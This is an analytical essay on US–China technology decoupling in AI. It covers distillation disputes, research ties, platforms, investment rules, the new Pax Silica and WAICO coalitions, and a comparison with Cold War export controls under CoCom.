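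On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He promised to help American companies detect such campaigns and to look for ways to punish the entities behind them. The day before, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reported that the Chinese Foreign Ministry called the American claims "utterly groundless".

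In September three US agencies alleged that six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, had used millions of exchanges to extract American models' capabilities, according to The New Indian Express' *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation was a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against the companies. In July the ministry had also said that many American companies distilled Chinese models, but DeepSeek, for one, expressly permits distillation of its R1 model, which weakens the comparison.

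The American and Chinese governments disagree more about whether distillation is wrong than about whether it happens. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. The documents Reuters reviewed confirm that Chinese developers train on answers from American models, but do not establish how many answers the leading labs collected.

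How much distillation has helped Chinese models is also disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data. The best evidence that it matters comes from one unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), who said that Z.ai delayed its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026. It still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, so the safeguards seem to have slowed the company without stopping it.

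### Research

Governments have restricted research exchange. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to China's military. In 2023 China's main academic database, CNKI, suspended foreign universities' access to parts of its collection. Neither government has a general ban on its scientists writing papers with colleagues in the other country.

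American and Chinese researchers still write many papers together. They collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But their joint work makes up a small share of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The journalist Will Knight, writing in Wired, counted the conference's 2025 papers and found that roughly 3 percent had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, about the same share as in 2024.

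Joint US–China publications in AI roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but rose by only 2.1 percent in the final year, according to Stanford figures quoted in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026). That paper also found that the share of machine learning papers with international co-authors fell between 2020 and 2024, and linked this to less collaboration between the two countries. Political tension is a plausible cause, but the pandemic also began in 2020 and kept researchers at home.

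The share of Chinese papers written with foreigners can fall while their number rises. If Chinese scientists write 100 papers, 25 of them with foreigners, and later write 200, 40 of them with foreigners, the international share drops from 25 to 20 percent. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that between 2018 and 2022 China's international share fell in all 20 fields it examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security policy were the main cause, one would expect a larger drop in engineering, which has far more military uses. The paper points instead to the growth of research within China.

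Separation is more visible at conferences. *A Silicon Curtain Is Descending Across the Semiconductor World* (Cytera, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, compares two chip industry events. The public programme of the 2026 ISSCC, a leading conference on chip design, listed no plenary speaker from a major Chinese chip or AI company, but the trade fair SEMICON China still had speakers from the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Siemens. Cytera, who has worked in the chip industry, concluded that advanced collaboration was retreating into groups of allies while trade in older technology continued, and that this was "not a clean decoupling".

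His ISSCC evidence is thin, because a conference has only a handful of plenary speakers and the organisers choose them. Researchers submit the ordinary papers themselves, and in 2023 Chinese institutions overtook American ones in the number accepted. Chinese engineers may therefore still be presenting at the conference even if they aren't giving plenary talks.

A less visible division is developing in the tools that scientists use. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles for language models used in research. After adjusting for other differences between papers, he estimated that 37.1 percent of those with Chinese affiliations used a Chinese open model in 2026, compared with 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. The American labs' access bans may partly explain the gap, along with language and habit. Even so, some researchers with no visible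 link to China used Chinese models without any rule requiring it.

### Platforms

Online platforms are the most separated of the four areas, largely because of the Great Firewall. China blocked YouTube and Facebook in 2009, and Google closed its mainland search service in 2010 after a dispute over censorship and hacking. People in China therefore mostly use Chinese services to search, chat and shop online.

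The United States added to the division in 2019 with an export ban on Huawei that helped to produce incompatible software. Huawei's new phones could still run the open-source version of Android, Google's operating system, but they came without Google's app store, maps or Gmail. This made the phones much less attractive abroad, but it made little difference in China, where those services were already unavailable. Huawei then developed its own system, HarmonyOS, and the version it released for China in 2024 no longer runs Android apps.

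Chinese platforms have reached Americans more easily than American ones have reached the Chinese public. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, had about 170 million American users in 2024, when Congress passed a law to force its sale or ban it. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business, and ByteDance kept just under 20 percent.

### Investment

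Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain AI systems, and have required them to report others. The rules generally exempt publicly traded shares, so an American fund that could not finance a Chinese AI lab privately may still be able to buy its shares once it goes public.

Most of the retreat came before any American legal barrier was in force. American venture capital investment in China fell by more than two-thirds, from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters published in 2023. By then, Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies, and investors could see that American restrictions were likely.

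Chinese entrepreneurs founded Manus, which makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark invested in Manus, which reportedly led the US Treasury to ask whether the deal fell under its new rules. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that year. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, but China blocked the purchase in 2026.

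Manus remained within Beijing's reach after moving to Singapore. Similarly, American chip controls and Anthropic's ownership rule still apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries there. In each case, the restrictions depend on a company's origin or owners, wherever it is based.

### Counting rules and measuring flows

Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei tried to measure decoupling across technology as a whole in "Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling" (2024). Patents cite the earlier inventions they build on, so the economists compared how readily American and Chinese patents cite each other with how readily they cite patents from their own country. The possible results range from two separate bodies of technology, if inventors never cite across the border, to a single shared one, if they do so as freely as at home.

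By this measure, the two countries grew steadily more integrated over the first two decades of the century. China's dependence on American technology rose in the first decade and fell in the second. The period includes 2018 and 2019, when Washington barred exports to Huawei and commentators announced a tech cold war, so anyone counting new restrictions would have concluded that the technologies were already separating. But patents reflect research done years earlier, and the data end before the chip controls of 2022, so they cannot show whether integration has since reversed.

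Even current figures can mislead if one area is taken to represent all of AI. OpenRouter's data for July 2026 alone would suggest that American companies face hardly any barrier to Chinese AI, while Facebook's absence from China would suggest a complete division since 2009. Averaging the areas does not solve the problem, because a barrier in one can increase traffic in another. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese labs to design the cheap, more efficient models that American companies now run. A barrier in one area could also reduce traffic in another. If tighter limits on rented chips and distillation delay the next Chinese models, American companies will have fewer new ones to download.

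## How the division compares with the Cold War

For 45 years Western governments tried to keep advanced technology out of the Soviet bloc. Their embargo is the part of the Iron Curtain that most resembles today's chip controls, and technology leaked through it the whole time.

### The first embargo

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear goods and industrial goods with possible military uses, and all had to consent before an item was added or removed. A government that wanted to allow the sale of a listed item to the Soviet bloc usually had to ask the others for an exception, and a single objection could block the sale. But no treaty bound the members,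 and each enforced the lists under its own laws. According to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, only the United States also controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

At first the lists covered many ordinary industrial goods. *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how members made large cuts in 1954 and 1958, and over time removed most raw materials and traditional industrial goods. They kept high technology on the lists and added new products as Western companies developed them. The Soviet bloc could therefore buy grain, ships and many kinds of machinery, but not the best computers.

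The Soviet Union could buy some less powerful Western computers. Britain disliked many of the restrictions and used the exceptions procedure to sell computers, according to Leese (2023), in *The Cold War Computer Arms Race*. In March 1974 the Nixon administration raised the processing speed above which an American computer needed a special licence, and in exchange tightened the checks after a sale. Western inspectors living in the Soviet Union could visit the buyer and scale down a machine on the spot if it exceeded the agreed performance. Washington's 2026 conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China also combine a performance threshold with checks on users, but they do not require inspectors to be stationed in Chinese data centres.

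The Soviet bloc copied or stole what it could not buy. In the late 1960s Soviet planners decided to copy the IBM 360, a family of mainframes that all ran the same software. A compatible machine could use programs that Americans had already written. The resulting Ryad computers appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the 360's successor. The five-year plan released in 1970 called for a 260 percent increase in computer production, but Soviet factories could not make enough Ryads. Leese writes that Moscow made up the shortfall with Western machines and gave up most of its independent development.

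In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machine tools that CoCom clearly restricted. The Norwegian export papers described the tools as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese papers described them as older, unrestricted models. The tools helped make Soviet submarines quieter. Galeev and Sastry also found that Soviet buyers wasted much of what they obtained, because ministries competed for the same goods. A truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

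Leakage alone therefore does not refute the comparison with the Iron Curtain. Smuggled Nvidia chips and rented compute show that American controls are imperfect, but CoCom's were too. The comparison would fail on this point only if so much got through that the controls no longer put the rival at a disadvantage. CoCom's leaks never came close to that. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) reports that experts in 1985 estimated Soviet computing was 10 to 15 years behind, although the embargo was only one reason for the gap.

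### Trade, technology and allies

The largest difference is in trade. Goods trade between the United States and the Soviet Union was about $4.5 billion in 1979, or roughly $20 billion in today's money, and most of it was American grain. US–China goods trade was about $415 billion in 2025, some twenty times as much, even after falling by more than a quarter in a year.

This supports the contrast Liu Weidong drew in the Global Times roundtable between a selective silicon curtain and a nearly total Iron Curtain. The contrast is less accurate for Western Europe and Japan, because the old embargo was selective too. In 1981 the four largest exporters of high technology to the Soviet Union were West Germany, Japan, France and Italy, all CoCom members. The Iron Curtain was much closer to total for people, since most Soviet citizens could not travel to the West.

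The technical gap is also much smaller now. Dan Wang estimated the American lead in models at six to nine months. The hardware gap is wider, since a Huawei chip that went on sale in 2026 still lags one that Nvidia released in 2022, but it is far less than 10 to 15 years. Wellman compared the 38.4 million computers in use in the United States at the end of 1987 with planned Soviet production of tens of thousands a year. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares a total with an annual rate, but ten years of Soviet production at that rate would still have come to less than a million machines.

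Politics held Soviet computing back as well. In 1983 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet general staff, told the former US official Leslie Gelb that his country could not make computers widely available "for reasons you know well". The Soviet government kept printers and photocopiers under guard, and it had reason to fear computers in people's homes. China's leaders solved this problem by censoring a network that more than a billion people use.

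The Soviet Union also had little that Western computer makers needed. Its computers seldom crossed borders even within the Eastern bloc, as Galeev and Sastry note. American and Chinese AI developers, by contrast, have relied on the same few companies, above all TSMC and ASML, and American manufacturers need minerals that China processes. The Soviet Union did have some leverage over America's allies through natural gas. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments resisted, and the administration gave way within months.

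Ideology divides the two sides less neatly than it did in the Cold War. Moscow promoted communism as a model for every country, whereas Beijing promotes "digital sovereignty", the principle that each state may choose its own path in digital technology. China set out this principle in a paper for a UN meeting in July 2026. A government can accept it without becoming more like China. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) describes a shift from ideology to "technological sovereignty vs. dependency". Some American commentators still see a contest between democracy and autocracy, and Chinese censorship and surveillance give them reason to, but Washington's AI coalition includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies.

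CoCom's members quarrelled constantly but regularly coordinated their controls, and Galeev and Sastry see no such alignment today. The United States now relies more on its own rules, which it applies to foreign factories that use American technology. This gives Washington more reach than it had in CoCom but makes the barrier less stable. Removing an item from CoCom's lists required every member's consent, whereas one administration can relax the chip rules by itself, as the Trump administration did in January 2026.

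### Two coalitions and the countries between them

Pax Silica, which the United States launched on 12 December 2025, is the nearest thing to a Western bloc in AI. Its first signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India joined in February 2026, and the European Union, Germany and several Latin American countries followed in June. By August it had about two dozen members, all of which had signed a non-binding declaration on securing supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, has taken part without signing.

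Li Zheng, who also took part in the Global Times roundtable, thinks Pax Silica shows that Washington has moved from blocking a rival (阻断对手) to reshaping the whole industrial system around it (重塑生态). The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙), meaning strict controls on a few critical technologies. In Li's view, Washington now wants to organise investment, technical standards, minerals and industrial parks so that its partners build their AI industries on an American base and find it hard to leave.

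The coalition's projects lend this reading some support. In the Philippines, Pax Silica is to include a 4,000-acre industrial hub. CoCom never attempted such a project, since its job was only to stop sales. But Washington has added the new strategy to the old one. Li himself calls export controls the foundation of American policy, and Washington extended them to remote access nine months after he wrote.

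China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba as founders. WAICO's stated purpose is cooperation on AI and AI governance. Xi Jinping has offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. The ministry's account of the agreement mentions no obligation for members to use Chinese chips or withhold technology from anyone, so WAICO is not equivalent to CoCom.

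WAICO membership does not establish loyalty to Beijing either. Despite its distrust of China, Vietnam signed on 31 July along with Brunei, Iran, Togo and others, according to Fudan University (2026). WAICO had 38 members by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In August 2026 the United States was preparing to tell dozens of countries that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). The State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." At that point only Kazakhstan, an important source of minerals,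 belonged to both groups.

Although almost no country has joined both groups, more than 100 of the UN's 193 members had joined neither in mid-August, even counting every EU country as covered by the EU's own signature. Joining one group also does not stop a country from dealing with the other side. Singapore helped to found Pax Silica, and in May the Trump administration assured it that membership did not oblige it to choose a side, according to a September commentary in Caixin Global. According to the commentary, Singapore received the letter in August, although the earlier reports described only a draft. The commentary argues that Singapore cannot comply, because a ban on Chinese models would damage its economy and would not work.

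Singapore's membership of Pax Silica did not win it Washington's full trust either. The chip rule of November 2026 named it as a likely place for chips to be diverted, along with Indonesia and Brazil, two founders of WAICO. In South Korea, another founder of Pax Silica, a presidential adviser promotes "sovereign AI", built on a country's own technology, to governments wary of both powers. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) predicts that most states will manage their dependence on each power in this way, technology by technology, without choosing a side. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects that AI may become more multipolar and fragmented, partly because rising defence budgets could help suppliers in smaller countries grow.

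Many states dealt with both sides in the first Cold War too. Neutral Finland was the fifth-largest exporter of high technology to the Soviet Union in 1981, and Nokia was probably Moscow's main Western supplier of telecommunications equipment. Yet Jensen-Eriksen found that the Finnish authorities tried to stop companies from passing on embargoed Western goods, partly because they feared American retaliation and partly to depend less on Moscow. But Finland's security police believed in 1979 that "substantial amounts" of embargoed technology were still getting through.

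During the Cold War, American officials reacted to countries that hedged between the two sides much as they do now. In 1976 a Pentagon task force proposed selling neutral states only the technology that Washington would also sell to the Soviet Union. Hedging by third countries is evidence that the world is not split in two, but it does not distinguish the present rivalry from the Cold War, because the world was not fully divided then either.

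### Critics of the label, and the security case for it

*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed 62 academic publications, all from 2024 or earlier, that used the term "AI cold war". It found three main criticisms of the label: that it exaggerates China's abilities, that it serves American technology companies and defence contractors, and that it encourages militarisation and discourages cooperation.

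*Is There an AI Cold War?* (Bryson and Malikova, 2021) is the best-known attempt to test the Cold War label with data. It listed every company that had registered at least two international patents in a main AI category in 2019, then compared the companies' patents and stock market value by region. On both measures the United States exceeded China, Europe and the rest of the world combined. Europe had about as many patents as China, and the rest of the world had more than the two together. Bryson and Malikova concluded that AI did not have two poles, and suspected that some people were spreading the idea that it did to discourage European regulation.

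The regional totals that He and Heeks quote from this work, $9.8 billion for American companies and $1.5 billion for Chinese ones, cannot be right. Google's parent company alone was worth about a trillion dollars in 2020. The error probably arose because the original chart is in thousands of euros, but it does not affect the ranking.

The ranking is weak evidence against a cold war, however. Soviet companies had no stock market value, and the Soviet economy was always much smaller than the American one, yet there was still a Cold War. The method also gives no market value to private companies such as Huawei. Bryson and Malikova wrote that they had not proved "that there is no new cold war". Their data do count against the narrower claim that Europe was so weak in AI that it had to side with Washington.

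Supporters of the comparison point first to security. Most advances in AI have both civilian and military uses, and software is harder to contain than missiles. China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized" warfare, and the Pentagon wants AI to give it "decisive superiority on the battlefield". On this view, heavy trade with China increases the danger, because ordinary business can transfer military technology. Leese, a US Navy captain, argues that this happened in the 1970s, when détente gave Moscow access to Western computers, and that Washington has forgotten the lesson in dealing with China. The narrow technical gap strengthens the argument, because a rival that is months behind can use a stolen design at once, while one that is ten years behind may be unable to make much of it.

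Leese also argues that American computing, and the weapons built on it, convinced Soviet commanders that they could not keep up. His main evidence is a private conversation in which Ogarkov told Gelb that the Soviet Union would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. Gelb made the conversation public nine years later, and in it Ogarkov blamed the Soviet system, not the embargo. His remarks support the claim that computers mattered to military power better than the claim that withholding them decided the Cold War.

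Events since 2024 have weakened the first criticism most, and it is no longer plausible that China is too far behind to be a serious competitor. One of the works in the review cited 61 notable machine learning models from the United States and only 15 from China. Then in early 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as some leading American models, and by 2026 American companies were building products on Chinese models. Fears of a rival's progress can still be exaggerated. A 1973 report for the Pentagon wrongly described the Soviet Union as closing the computer gap.

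The criticism about commercial interests also needs revising, since American companies now disagree about the controls. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, opposes them, while Anthropic supports them. A company can gain from playing down the rivalry as well as from playing it up. The critics' worry that third countries would have to choose sides has held up better, because the draft letter of August 2026 proposed making them choose.

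### Does the metaphor create the division?

Graham Webster, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, rejected the "cold war" label in 2018, soon after it became popular. He argued that it left out how much the two countries depended on each other and that a lazy analogy could make conflict more likely. Several works in He and Heeks' review develop the second point. American officials who believe they are in a cold war restrict trade and research. Chinese leaders take the restrictions as proof of hostility and use them to rally local governments and companies behind a national AI effort, which then seems to confirm the American belief.

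Each step is plausible, and there is some evidence of harm. The US Justice Department's "China Initiative", a 2018–2022 campaign against economic espionage, left many scientists of Chinese descent afraid and led some to consider leaving the country. But the harm came from investigations and prosecutions. To blame the metaphor, one would have to show that officials would have acted differently without it.

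The simplest rival explanation is that China's growing power produced both the rhetoric and the restrictions. Internal documents could help distinguish between the explanations if they showed that officials chose a harsher measure because they saw the rivalry as a cold war, not because of intelligence about Chinese weapons. Experiments could test whether voters or officials who read about a "cold war" support tougher controls than those who read the same facts described as "competition". On the Chinese side, researchers would need to find responses to American rhetoric that came before any new restriction, since a company that has just lost its chip supplier would look for another regardless of the rhetoric. A literature review cannot supply this evidence because it records only what writers have argued.

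The history of the controls also fits the theory poorly. The cold war label was as common in 2025 as in 2022, yet the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and reopened chip sales to China. If the metaphor has an effect, commercial pressure and a trade deal were enough to outweigh it. The draft letter could do more than any phrase to create two blocs, because it would penalize joining both.
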